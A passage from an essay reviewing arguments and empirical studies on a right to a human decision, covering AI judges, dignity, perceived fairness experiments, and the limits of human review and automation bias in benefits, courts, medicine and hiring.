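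Mercy can also be unfair. A judge who thinks "that could have been me" probably thinks it most readily about people like herself. Tasioulas repeats an example from *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in which one American judge admitted 5% of asylum seekers and another admitted 88%. Differences between their cases might account for part of the gap, and mercy for another part, but an applicant who came before the harsher judge would still have felt that the outcome depended on luck.

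### Bearing the weight

The American philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), bases her argument on recognition respect, a term she takes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. It means giving proper weight, in deciding how to act, to the fact that someone is a person. It differs from esteem, because a judge may think very little of a burglar and still owe him recognition respect. Her argument has roughly these steps:

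1. Everyone is entitled to recognition respect simply as a human moral agent.
2. If a decision goes to the core of someone's life, this respect requires somebody to bear its moral weight, by endorsing the judgment for this particular person with an awareness of what it will mean for them.
3. Only a moral agent can do that, and an AI system is not one, because it lacks self-consciousness, emotion and a share in human vulnerability.
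4. So if an AI system makes such a decision and a human merely reports it, the person does not receive the respect they are due, even if the decision is right.

Susienka is thinking of decisions such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, especially where the decision-maker already has a relationship with the person affected. A doctor has duties to her own patients and a judge to the defendants in his court. If they pass on a machine's conclusion, they fail to do something that they in particular owed. Susienka's complaint would therefore remain even if the hospital were fully insured against mistakes and the machine had made none.

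The argument depends mainly on step 2, and many human decisions don't satisfy it. A magistrate hearing forty cases in a morning may feel nothing about the thirty-ninth. Susienka accepts this, writing that recognition respect goes unmet when the responsibility never feels salient to anyone. But then a right to a human decision gives people only a chance of the respect she describes.

Step 2 also does not require a human to work out the answer. A doctor could take a diagnosis from a machine, check that the proposed treatment suits her patient, and recommend it as her own advice. She would take responsibility for it, and the patient would still benefit from the machine's accuracy. Susienka doubts that such arrangements would protect people. She cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warns that people placed in the loop may be reluctant to intervene and may become "moral crumple zones", blamed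 for systems they only partly control. If Yeung is right, people will often sign off on decisions without giving the endorsement that Susienka wants.

In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, the philosopher Janna van Grunsven (2026) thinks that the person in the courtroom needs to be seen as well as respected. She draws on the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, for whom seeing another person justly is endless work, because people keep changing and any fixed picture of them is already a mistake. Van Grunsven mentions autistic people, whose gestures others have long misread as meaningless, and parents who gradually learn to read them. A judge might likewise learn during a hearing that a flat voice does not show a lack of remorse, while software trained on earlier judgments could keep repeating that misreading. But human judges made it first,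 and van Grunsven grants that people fail to see others justly all the time and that technology might sometimes help them do it better.

### Reasons, answerability and solidarity

Tasioulas begins with the case for AI judges. India has a backlog of 30 million cases and Brazil one of 80 million, and many people never go to court because they cannot afford it. Software could make justice quicker, cheaper and more consistent. The American law professor Eugene Volokh adds that if expert lawyers found a machine's written judgments at least as persuasive as a human judge's, only an irrational attachment to the familiar would stop us from using the machine as a judge. In 2023 Tasioulas thought software was far from meeting that standard, but his argument does not depend on this. Volokh considers only the result, while Tasioulas finds three further values in the process.

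The most familiar argument for human judges is explainability. Someone who loses a case needs the legal reasons so that she can check whether the decision follows the law and challenge it if it doesn't. Software can get the right result for the wrong reason. One program told pictures of wolves from pictures of huskies by detecting snow. Another, Lex Machina, forecasts the outcome of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, using facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. Its forecasts are useful to a company deciding whether to sue, but no judge could give such facts as reasons for ruling against someone. The argument would no longer hold if software decided on legal grounds and reported them accurately.

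The concern about answerability would remain after that change. When a court punishes an adult, it treats her as responsible for what she did, a form of respect we do not show small children or animals. Tasioulas suggests that this respect is complete only if the person passing sentence can take responsibility too. The people who designed the software bear much responsibility, but only distantly and as a group. Tasioulas cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who would choose the algorithm herself but reports that the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge, even if a human would make more mistakes.

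Tasioulas uses "solidarity" to mean a relationship between people who both live by reasons. Citizens plan their lives around the law using the same capacity for reason that officials use to apply it to them, and each side can recognise this capacity in the other. He admits that this solidarity can lose all its value if the law is grossly unjust or officials keep making mistakes.

These values show that something is lost when a machine judges, but not how much the loss matters. Tasioulas thinks it matters most when a decision, unlike the timing of a traffic light, seriously affects someone and requires balancing values on which reasonable people differ. He also suggests that people may have a right to live in a society that reserves enough important decisions to humans, but he does not specify which ones. This is a plausible aim for a society, but it does not help an individual much, because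 a woman refused a benefit, for example, could not show that hers had to be one of the reserved decisions.

### What the deciders lose

People who hand over decisions may lose something too. Susienka borrows the American philosopher John Dewey's idea that democracy depends on citizens having a sense of effective responsibility for their society. Applying a law to a particular person forces a judge or juror to ask whether the law is right. Susienka's examples include people who refused to obey the Fugitive Slave Act, which required Americans to return people who had escaped from slavery, and juries that acquit because they think a law is unjust. The value of applying a law accurately depends on whether the law is good. Software that applied the Fugitive Slave Act without error would have sent more people back to slavery.

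Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (2026), are concerned with the standing of judges. They distinguish the intrinsic dignity that everyone has, which technology can dishonour but not reduce, from social dignity, which depends on a person's role and can rise or fall. Judges' social dignity comes partly from their robes and titles, but also from the work of reaching decisions and giving reasons for them. A judge who relies on an opaque score cannot fully explain the decision and may slowly lose the skill of reasoning through cases. Tamez and Symons would let judges use AI that explains its output, provided that the judge makes the final decision. They doubt that AI could replace a trusted colleague, because a judge feels pressure to think again when a colleague she respects disagrees with her, but may simply ignore a machine.

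Tamez and Symons consider the objection that fairer sentences and fewer prisoners would be worth some loss of status for judges. They answer mostly that the benefits so far are too small and uncertain, and that sentencing involves more than predicting risk. That may be true of present tools, but it leaves open what to do if the benefits become large. It would be hard to justify a wrongful sentence to a prisoner on the grounds that it preserved the judge's dignity. Judges can also damage that dignity without software. Tamez and Symons recall that Richard Posner retired as an appeal judge partly because his colleagues treated people who had no lawyer with disdain. The standing of judges matters to everyone else mainly because courts need public trust, and more accurate courts might earn more of it.

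### Huq's case against the right

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq argues that no general right to a human decision can be justified, although Susienka names him as an advocate of such a right. Huq focuses on decisions that the state makes in large numbers and has enough past data to predict well. These include decisions about welfare, hiring, bail and sentencing, but not most of the questions that trials now settle. He examines four possible grounds for the right and finds that none supports a general right.

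One consideration is accuracy over the whole population. Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. The story is troubling, but it cannot establish a general right to a human decision, because a human official might have refused other people whom the software would have approved. Where machines make fewer mistakes overall, accuracy is a reason for using them.

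Another ground for a right to a human decision is the person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons. Many accepted human decisions offer neither. An examiner marks a script without hearing from the candidate, and an employer may throw away an application without giving a reason. Where people have a strong interest in being heard, an office can ask for their side before its software decides, although this won't satisfy those who think being heard requires a human listener.

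Huq also considers whether the state acts badly if its decisions are not reasoned enough or not tailored enough to the individual. A human official working from the same file also generalises, as the loan officer did with the 100 applicants, and a right to a human decision does not guarantee an interview.

The remaining ground for a right to a human decision is harm to people outside the decision, which economists call a negative externality. If every landlord in a city used the same faulty screening software, an applicant it wrongly rejected might find nowhere to live, and her family would suffer too. But the city could deal with that by regulating the software or breaking up the market, while letting each tenant ask for a human decision would help only those who knew to ask.

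Huq observes that machine decisions already contain much human judgment, because people choose the data and the goal, as Uber's staff did when they set their cutoffs. In his view, the demand for a human decision is about when humans take part, not whether they do. This is a useful correction, but it does not refute Susienka's argument, because someone who writes a rule cannot bear the weight of a later decision about a stranger.

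He proposes replacing the right with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. In statistics, a score is calibrated if, at every score, the predicted event happens as often as the score predicts. For example, 20% of the people who score 0.20 for default go on to default.

Calibration is weaker than it sounds. If 20% of all applicants default, software that gives every one of them a score of 0.20 is perfectly calibrated and useless, because it cannot tell a good borrower from a bad one. Nor does calibration guarantee equal treatment. Imagine a score for reoffending that is calibrated in two districts, and judges who detain everyone who scores 0.60:

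| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| People who score 0.60 (detained) | 50 | 20 |
| People who score 0.20 (released) | 50 | 80 |
| Detained people who would not have reoffended | 20 | 8 |
| All people who would not have reoffended | 60 | 72 |
| Share of harmless people detained | 33% | 11% |

A harmless person in the north is three times as likely to lose her liberty, although a score of 0.60 means the same in both places.

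Huq intends his right to deal with due process, privacy and discrimination, so it has to include more than statistical calibration. Its great advantage is that one successful lawsuit could correct the software for everyone, whereas an official who steps in for Catherine Taylor helps only her. Its weakness is that a system can perform very well on average and still hold a false record about Taylor, so she would also need a way to correct her own case.

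### A double standard?

The case for human decisions may rest partly on holding machines to a higher standard than people. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue that people expect an unrealistic degree of transparency from automated decisions, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. A judge can state her reasons, but she can't inspect the workings of her own brain, and the reasons she states may not be the ones that moved her.

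The jury is a difficult example for defenders of human judgment. It is Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's model of role-reversible judgment, but it does badly by Tasioulas's standard of explainability, because jurors deliberate in secret and usually give no reasons for their verdict. Tamez and Symons acknowledge that courts tolerate this secrecy, and answer that juries follow trustworthy procedures and that responsibility for a decision can be traced to an individual. The argument about procedures could come to apply to software too, if independent testers examined it thoroughly enough. It is also odd to say that responsibility can be traced to an individual when jurors decide as a group and answer to no one for their votes.

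Tasioulas anticipates the objection that he compares real machines with ideal judges. He replies that we can at least hope for a human judge who explains her decisions, answers for them and acts in a spirit of solidarity, while it makes no sense to hope for this from an AI system. This reply may not satisfy a defendant whose judge is bored and careless.

Still, the charge of unfairness doesn't defeat every argument for human decisions. It is unfair to reject software for errors, prejudice or secrecy that we tolerate in officials, but it is fair to expect an apology for an accident from the driver and not from the car. If only people can be answerable for decisions, then anyone who wants an answerable decision-maker needs a human one, and the fact that officials often fall short is a reason to demand better officials.

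### Four hundred wrong decisions

A right to a human decision could lead to more wrong decisions where software is more accurate than people. Suppose an office has 10,000 benefit claims to decide, and its software would get 8% of them wrong while its staff would get 12% wrong. If staff decided every claim, they would make 1,200 wrong decisions instead of the software's 800.

The 400 is a net figure, because the software helps some claimants and harms others. Suppose the software and the staff would both go wrong on the same 300 claims. Then 500 claimants would get a wrong decision only from the software, and 900 only from the staff. Each of the 500 could truthfully complain that a human would have decided her case correctly. The office would have to tell her that it used the software for the sake of 900 other people, who would never know they had benefited.

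A right to opt out of automated decisions adds fewer mistakes than a ban on them. If a quarter of the claimants choose a human and their cases are no harder to judge than the rest, the staff make 300 mistakes in 2,500 cases and the software makes 600 in 7,500. The total of 900 is 100 more than if the software had decided every case. The claimants who opt out also bear much of the extra risk themselves. They accept a 12% chance of a wrong decision instead of 8%, which some may think reasonable in exchange for having a person consider their case.

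Some errors hurt people other than the person being judged. When a court wrongly grants bail, the victim of the defendant's next crime suffers for the mistake. An inspector who wrongly clears a violent father puts the child at risk. In such cases the preference of the person being judged cannot settle the matter, because others have as much at stake.

Huq reports that in 2018 community pressure led Flint, Michigan, to stop using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and return to human decisions, which found far fewer. Dignity doesn't require a human to choose which pipes to dig up. Residents may have had other reasons to distrust the tool, but the change harmed households whose defective pipes stayed in the ground.

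Counting errors also assumes that everyone agrees on what an error is. There is a right answer to whether a claimant earned more than the limit last month, but it is harder to say whether a bail decision is right. Sunstein argues that algorithms make better bail decisions, and Tasioulas criticises him for counting only how well they predict flight and reoffending. A judge may also have to consider the gravity of the charge, the strength of the evidence and the effect on the defendant's dependants. Two judges who weigh these differently may both be reasonable, in which case the 12% would include some decisions that are not mistakes.

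### When the machine judges better

If machines judge better than people, the remaining arguments for human decisions are that a human contributes something other than a correct answer. These arguments are most convincing for criminal punishment, because a prison sentence condemns the offender as well as confining him, and condemnation has to come from someone. Answerability, recognition respect and citizens' self-rule all support keeping a human judge or jury here, but they give much less reason to object if software clears people. A court could let reliable software dismiss weak prosecutions and still require a human to convict, using the software's accuracy to prevent the worst mistakes.

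Medicine needs a different division of labour between people and machines. A patient with a tumour is owed the most accurate diagnosis available, and a doctor who overrules a more accurate machine to preserve her own role fails him. He also needs a person to take responsibility for recommending the treatment and stay with him while he decides, which a machine cannot do. Similarly, when an insurer refuses to pay for an operation, software may have worked out correctly that the policy does not cover it, but someone at the company should have to consider whether to enforce the policy against this patient.

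The case for a human decision on benefits depends on what the law requires the office to decide. No one has much of a claim to have a human add up her contributions. But if the law allows extra help for exceptional hardship, the office has to judge what counts as exceptional. Because that judgment involves mercy and the balancing of values, the claimant has a reason to want a person to make it.

The claim to a human decision is weakest for ordinary loans and job applications. Lenders and employers do not judge on behalf of the public, so the argument from self-rule hardly applies. Most refusals also do not affect what Susienka calls our greatest vulnerabilities, those concerning liberty, health and relationships, though a refusal that makes someone lose her home comes much closer to doing so.

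Susienka would not force a human decision on people who do not want one, even in the most serious cases. She accepts that someone who has suffered repeated prejudice in the courts might prefer an AI judge. A defendant with that history could reasonably doubt that a human judge would give her the recognition respect on which the right depends.

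## Do people feel degraded by automated decisions?

People who say that software treats people as objects are making a moral claim, but often they are also guessing how such treatment feels. Researchers have tested that guess mostly by asking people to imagine a decision. Participants tend to say that an AI treats them more like an object than a human decision-maker would. But they also resent bad news from humans, and much of their dislike of automated decisions seems to come from doubts about the software's accuracy.

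### Where the percentage came from

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) asked 19 people in a small British city to think aloud while reading 15 fictional cases each. In every case, software had decided against someone, for example by refusing a loan or a promotion, charging more for car insurance or freezing a bank account. After reading about the promotion, one participant said sarcastically that this "really makes you feel like a valued employee". Another regretted the lack of any "sense of negotiation", and one woman called the computer rude.

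The phrase in the title came from a participant who thought the software had ignored a man's actual ability and simply given him a 20% chance of success. This complaint is about statistics, which people also use when they make decisions. Some participants had no such complaint. One agreed with refusing a loan to an applicant who had existing debts and had already shown an inability to repay. Another found it hard to say whether a decision was fair when a computer just does what people tell it.

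These interviews show what people object to, but not whether they object more to decisions made by software than to those made by humans, because no human decided any of the cases. The researchers had also dropped questions about interpersonal treatment from their questionnaire because people in a trial run struggled to answer them about a computer. Every case also ended badly, so some of the anger at the software may have been disappointment at the result. In a follow-up survey of 325 people, those who thought an outcome undeserved also tended to think the process unfair (a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match).

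### Good news and bad news

An experiment has to vary both the outcome and the decider to separate disappointment from dislike of the decider. In *AI Decision Making with Dignity?*, Bankins, Formosa and colleagues (2022) asked 446 North American workers to imagine that they worked for an invented company. Each read up to three short stories about hiring, training, bonuses, work allocation, promotion or dismissal. In one, an employee badly wanted a place on a training course, and either a manager or an AI looked at the same data and decided whether to recommend her.

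Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how respectfully the decider had treated them. On another scale of 1 to 5, they said how far they agreed with statements such as that the decider was treating them "as if I were an object". The averages were:

| Who decided, and how | Respectful treatment | Treated like an object |
|---|---|---|
| Manager, in the worker's favour | 3.88 | 2.53 |
| AI, in the worker's favour | 3.29 | 3.42 |
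| Manager, against the worker | 3.06 | 3.05 |
| AI, against the worker | 2.92 | 3.62 |

Participants who received good news felt more respected by a manager than by an AI, with a difference of 0.59. Among those who received bad news, the difference was only 0.14 and was not statistically significant. Perhaps people value a manager's approval more than a program's.

Ratings for being treated like an object followed a different pattern. They were higher for the AI whatever it decided, and participants felt more like objects when an AI gave them what they wanted (3.42) than when a manager turned them down (3.05), so disappointment cannot explain the difference. But the feeling was mild, since a 3 meant neither agreeing nor disagreeing. Some participants may also have agreed that the AI treated them like objects because they think algorithms treat everything that way, without feeling degraded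 by it.

*Medical AI and human dignity* (Formosa, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) used the same method with 478 people and five medical decisions. Three were diagnoses (an anxiety disorder, an eye disease and skin cancer), and the other two were about who would get a kidney and who would get a ventilator. Participants again felt more like objects when an AI decided, by 0.48 to 0.69 points, regardless of the decision or its result.

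What made participants feel respected depended on the kind of decision. For the diagnoses, they felt more respected when a human decided, and the result made no significant difference. For the kidney and the ventilator, they felt more respected when they got what they needed, and it made no significant difference who decided. This contrast may be partly an artefact of how Formosa and colleagues classified the outcomes. They counted a skin cancer diagnosis as the good outcome because it explains the symptoms, but one participant felt fairly treated because the doctor had found no disease. If some people welcomed a diagnosis and others dreaded it, their reactions would have cancelled out in the average.

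People can also feel like numbers when a human decides. In the story, a doctor refused one participant a kidney or ventilator, and the participant complained of being "treated as a number in an equation".

### A day in robot court

Bankins and Formosa varied who decided and what they decided, but not the procedure. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) varied whether there was a hearing. They told 1,710 Americans about John Smith, who wanted either a refund for a damaged camera, bail, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. A human or an algorithm decided his case, with or without a hearing, and he always lost. At the algorithm's hearings, John spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions.

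On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. The gap was not significantly larger for the manslaughter case than for the camera case, although ten years in prison were at stake. A hearing raised the ratings by 0.30 points. In a second experiment, 5,086 people read only the bail story. The gap was 0.58 points, and a hearing raised the ratings by 0.29 points.

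People saw a decision as fairer when it came with a hearing, even when an algorithm made the decision. In the larger experiment, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.36 points for the human judge and 0.23 for the algorithm, a difference that could be due to chance. Making the decision easy to follow helped about as much as a hearing. An algorithm that offered both seemed no less fair to people than a human judge who offered neither.

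Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also asked what participants believed about the decider, and estimated how much of the gap in the bail case each belief explained:

| Belief about the decider | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| John felt he could voice his arguments | 2% |
| The decider understood his perspective | 12% |
| The decider considered all the relevant facts | 27% |
| The decider is usually correct | 29% |

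The three authors acknowledge that these percentages rest on strong assumptions that nobody can verify. If the percentages are roughly right, more than half of the gap came from doubts about the quality of the algorithm's work, even though the story described both deciders as highly accurate. Those doubts don't support the view that a machine should not judge people, however well it does so. That view could still account for some of the remaining 30% or so.

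### What people think machines miss

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge found that people were less willing to use healthcare from an AI than from a human and would pay less for it. They attributed this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is special about one's own case.

Longoni and colleagues' findings support this explanation. People who thought of themselves as more unusual resisted medical AI more, and the resistance disappeared when the care was described as personalised, when it was for somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision. If people thought automated care was degrading in itself, they would probably object to it for others too. The result also suggests that stories about John Smith may understate how people would feel if a robot judge decided their own case.

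Critics pointed out that participants clearly preferred the machine when they knew that it outperformed the human. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that people resist medical AI when all else is equal, and weigh this resistance along with other considerations. Either way, most people seem willing to accept a machine if it provides better care.

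Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge ran five experiments with 2,699 people for *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*. They concluded that people resist medical AI partly because they wrongly think they understand how human doctors decide. This fits Zerilli's suspicion that people overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are.

### Newer experiments

All of these experiments took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and participants who read about an "AI algorithm" had probably never had a long conversation with one. The preference for a human judge has persisted since then. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, asked 264 people to assess a legal decision and told them it came from a human, an AI or both together. Participants thought the AI's decision was less fair, both in its procedure and in how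 it treated people. They rated the joint decision much like the human one.

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, found the same in two experiments with 7,651 people, who judged decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. The gap disappeared if a human judge considered the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even when the judge barely examined it. Chen and colleagues warn that this invites "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate. The human reviews at Uber that the Amsterdam court dismissed as a symbolic act might have satisfied most of these participants.

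Job applicants also like to have a human involved. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, cites two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which applicants thought better of an organisation if a manager reviewed an AI's decision to reject them.

But applicants don't necessarily mind talking to a machine. The same review describes a field experiment in which Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 67,056 job applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them. Applicants interviewed by the AI were more likely to receive a job offer, start work and stay in the short term. Of those given a choice, 78% picked the AI. Some may have done so for convenience, since software can interview at any hour, but people seldom volunteer for something they find degrading. However, human recruiters assessed the answers and decided whom to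 hire, so the experiment can't show how applicants would feel if the AI that interviewed them also rejected them.

*Better Together* (2025) reports a less welcoming response at one recruitment platform, where 75% of the candidates invited to an AI interview did not complete it. Completion was more closely related to how much candidates wanted a job than to how well they were likely to do, so many of those who didn't finish may just have lost interest. Still, the interviews shifted the burden of screening from companies to applicants, and a candidate may reasonably resent spending time on an interview when nobody at the company does.

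### When people would rather not face a human

A human listener can be a disadvantage when the subject is embarrassing. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), the psychologist Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk about their health and feelings to an animated interviewer on a screen. Participants who believed the interviewer was automated were less afraid to disclose things about themselves, and showed their sadness more openly, than those who believed a person was controlling it. A claimant who must describe incontinence or a breakdown to a benefits office might also find software easier to talk to, because she wouldn't have to face an official's reaction, though she might get no sympathy either.

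People who expect prejudice from a human have another reason to prefer a machine. In the medical experiment, one participant approved of the AI because "There is no bias in its decision making". Only about 1% of the comments made this point, but nothing in the stories would have led participants to expect prejudice from the doctor.

In the 2026 experiments on judges, human review removed the whole fairness gap for white and for conservative participants, but only part of it for Black liberals, possibly because they have less confidence in what a human judge adds. If so, human review is least reassuring to people whom officials have given the most reason to distrust them.

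### Feeling degraded and being wronged

A person can be wronged without feeling degraded. She may not know that software scored her, or she may be used to brusque treatment. She may also be content because a human signed the decision, even though he never read her file. A woman can lose a job because of her sex whether an algorithm or a person makes the decision. But *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022), by the psychologist Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated in hiring than when a person did, because they saw less prejudice behind it.

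Feeling degraded also does not prove that anyone has done wrong. A man may feel humiliated because a woman failed him on his driving test, but she has not wronged him if he drove badly. In the personnel experiment, the manager used the same data whether the news was good or bad, yet the average rating for respect fell from 3.88 to 3.06 when it was bad. Participants were partly rating the result, which is a reason to ask, as Margalit does, whether people have sound grounds for feeling humiliated.

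The feelings still matter because distress is a harm in itself. If two procedures are equally accurate and cost the same, an office should use the one that upsets fewer people. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia add a practical reason from earlier research: people obey the law partly because they think it is fair. If a court's procedures seem unfair, people may become less willing to comply with its rulings.

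Complaints can also point to something a deployer has overlooked. One participant in Binns and colleagues' interviews noticed that nobody knew why a borrower had failed to repay, and suggested he might have become terminally ill. Others asked whether the person could have acted differently. These are good questions to ask a lender, whether its decisions are made by people or software.

Feelings are better evidence of a wrong when many people in the same position share them and can say what provoked them. If benefit claimants across a country take a fraud flag as an accusation, their reaction is evidence that the flag demeans them in Hellman's sense, even if the benefits office intended only a routine check. But if they resent the flag because they falsely believe the software is usually wrong, the office should first publish its error rate and see whether they still object.

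## Do human review and appeal restore control?

In the recent experiments on judges, participants were mostly satisfied with a human who barely examined the algorithm's recommendation, but being satisfied with a review is different from having control over the decision. Review gives a claimant some control only if the reviewer can discover that the software was wrong about her and change the result. An appeal gives her some control only if she can file it in time and win when she is right.

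### What a reviewer needs

A human in the loop is a person who must approve, or can change, what the software proposes before it takes effect. To correct a mistake, this person usually needs information that the software lacked. Suppose a benefits office's software flags a woman for hidden earnings because 4,000 euros arrived in her account. An official who has only the bank record will probably agree. If he phones her and learns that the money was an insurance payment for fire damage, he has a reason to clear her. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) explains that European data protection authorities take a similar view in their guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, which say that reviewers should consider sources besides the software's output and need the authority and competence to change the decision.

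Competence includes knowing how the software tends to fail. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical accident with Avola, a program that helps caseworkers decide benefit claims. The caseworker makes the final decision, but she may trust Avola because it seems only to apply the law. If a technical fault leads it to recommend a refusal, she may deny money to someone who qualifies. The scenario illustrates how people can defer to simple coded rules as well as to an opaque AI.

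A reviewer who sees that an automated decision is wrong may still have no authority to change it. Guillaud (2026), in *De la pantomime du contrôle humain*, retells a story from the researcher Antonio Aloisi, who was on an airport waiting list because an airline's algorithm had sold more tickets than there were seats. Staff gave the two free seats to the first two people on the list without asking about anyone's circumstances. In Aloisi's words, they were only a spokesperson for the algorithm's law. Taking people in order is a defensible rule, but the staff could not have made an exception for a passenger on the way to a funeral.

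Even reviewers with authority may avoid using it if they could suffer for disagreeing, like the Belgian judges who risk blame for releasing a prisoner against an algorithm's advice. The office largely decides what consequences its staff face for disagreeing, which fits the view in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) that oversight is a problem of organisational design first and of interface design second. Small inconveniences may matter too. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a ten-minute form, an official with a daily quota has a reason to agree.

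### Two hundred files a day

Reviewers also need time. Suppose the software flags 200 files a day and one official must approve each suspension of benefits. If she works eight hours without breaks, she has 2.4 minutes per file. If 20 of the flags are wrong and she catches a quarter of them, five claimants keep their benefits and 15 wrongly receive suspension letters with a human signature.

She may also make mistakes. If she wrongly clears 5% of the 180 claimants whom the software flagged correctly, she adds nine errors. The office then makes 24 wrong decisions instead of the 20 it would have made without her. Claimants as a group are still better off, because all her changes are in their favour, but the review has made the decisions less accurate.

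Giving each file 15 minutes would take 50 hours, or more than six working days for each day's flags. The office probably bought the software to avoid spending those hours. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, told the *Financial Times* that oversight fails for a similar reason, because overseers have many cases and a tight schedule (quoted in Ford School, 2025).

More time would not help people whose files never reach her. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If the software also rejects some new claims outright and the office sends her only the fraud flags, she can't correct a wrongful rejection, however careful she is. Similarly, if an office sends its staff only the cases in which the software is uncertain, they can't correct the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

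### Automation bias

Even reviewers with enough time may accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had people perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report a problem, participants using it noticed the problem 59% of the time, while those without an aid noticed the same problems 97% of the time. Some participants with the aid also followed its bad advice, even though their training and accurate instruments contradicted it.

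People make an error of omission when they overlook something because the machine did not flag it, and an error of commission when they act on the machine's bad advice. A benefits official makes the first if she misses a wrongful refusal that the software did not flag, and the second if she suspends a claimant on the software's advice despite payslips in the file that clear him.

Expertise doesn't remove the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer. It also describes an experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, who asked people to decide pretrial cases with and without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap.

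Reviewers can also adopt a bias they would not otherwise have shown. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates with advice from simulated AI models. Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the advice strongly favoured one race, they picked the AI's preferred candidates about 90% of the time. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they reject nobody without human review. If their reviewers behave like the study's participants, the review will not remove much bias.

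But Wilson and colleagues made their test hard to pass by using equally qualified white and non-white candidates, so none of the AI's preferences looked like a mistake on its own. A recruiter filling one post could not have detected the bias, though someone whose job was to compare the recommendations for hundreds of posts could have.

Other professionals have been much harder to sway. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on 19,545 real applications to a selective American university. The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate overall but put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Admissions officers saw a score from one of the two models, chosen at random, beside each application. A more favourable score did not meaningfully improve an applicant's chance of admission,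 even when the models disagreed widely.

The officers had essays and recommendation letters that the models had not used, and the university did not admit or reject anyone on the score alone. These are much better conditions for review than having 2.4 minutes to check a fraud flag. The experiment shows that the officers controlled the outcome, but not whether they decided well, since there is no agreed right answer about whom to admit. Applicants benefit from that control only if the officers' judgement is sound.

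Studies of other public services have found mixed results. Lee and colleagues report that staff screening child welfare calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reduced a racial disparity in the algorithm's recommendations. Under the algorithm alone, the share of cases sent for investigation would have differed by 20 percentage points between Black and white children, but the difference was 9 points after staff used their judgement. In a related study, call screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. In Kentucky, however, judges widened the racial gap by overriding a recommended default for bail more harshly for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

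Recruiters seem to make the fairest choices when they can look beyond the software's suggestions. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) measures the gender fairness of recruiters' choices, with higher scores being fairer. The AI's own recommendations scored at most 0.699, while the candidates recruiters chose from among them scored 0.791. Recruiters who skipped the recommendations and searched for themselves scored slightly higher, at 0.813, and those who searched after looking at the recommendations scored highest. A benefits official who can only approve or reject has no equivalent way to look beyond what the software suggests.

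### Laws that rely on reviewers

Lawmakers often require human oversight without checking whether the people assigned to it can provide it. Green (2021) examined 41 policies on government algorithms and found that they depend on people to catch errors that, on the available evidence, people cannot reliably catch. Green also found that the policies make faulty algorithms look safe, which helps agencies and vendors escape responsibility for the harm. Frontline staff may take the blame although they have little power over the system, and people who were wrongly refused often have to ask for a review themselves.

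Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review the case and decide whether to approve it. The admissions experiment suggests that oversight can work better than Green's critique implies, but an agency can't assume that its own reviewers resemble those admissions officers, so it should still have to provide the evidence he asks for. Public approval seems a weaker safeguard for unpopular groups, because voters who believe that most benefit claimants cheat might approve software that wrongly accuses some of them.

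Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) argue in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* that deployers should keep testing their reviewers. Human intervention exists partly to make organisations answerable for their decisions, they argue, and it will fail unless someone governs the people who intervene. The GDPR already requires deployers to assess the risks of much automated processing, and they would use that assessment to check whether reviewers influence the results.

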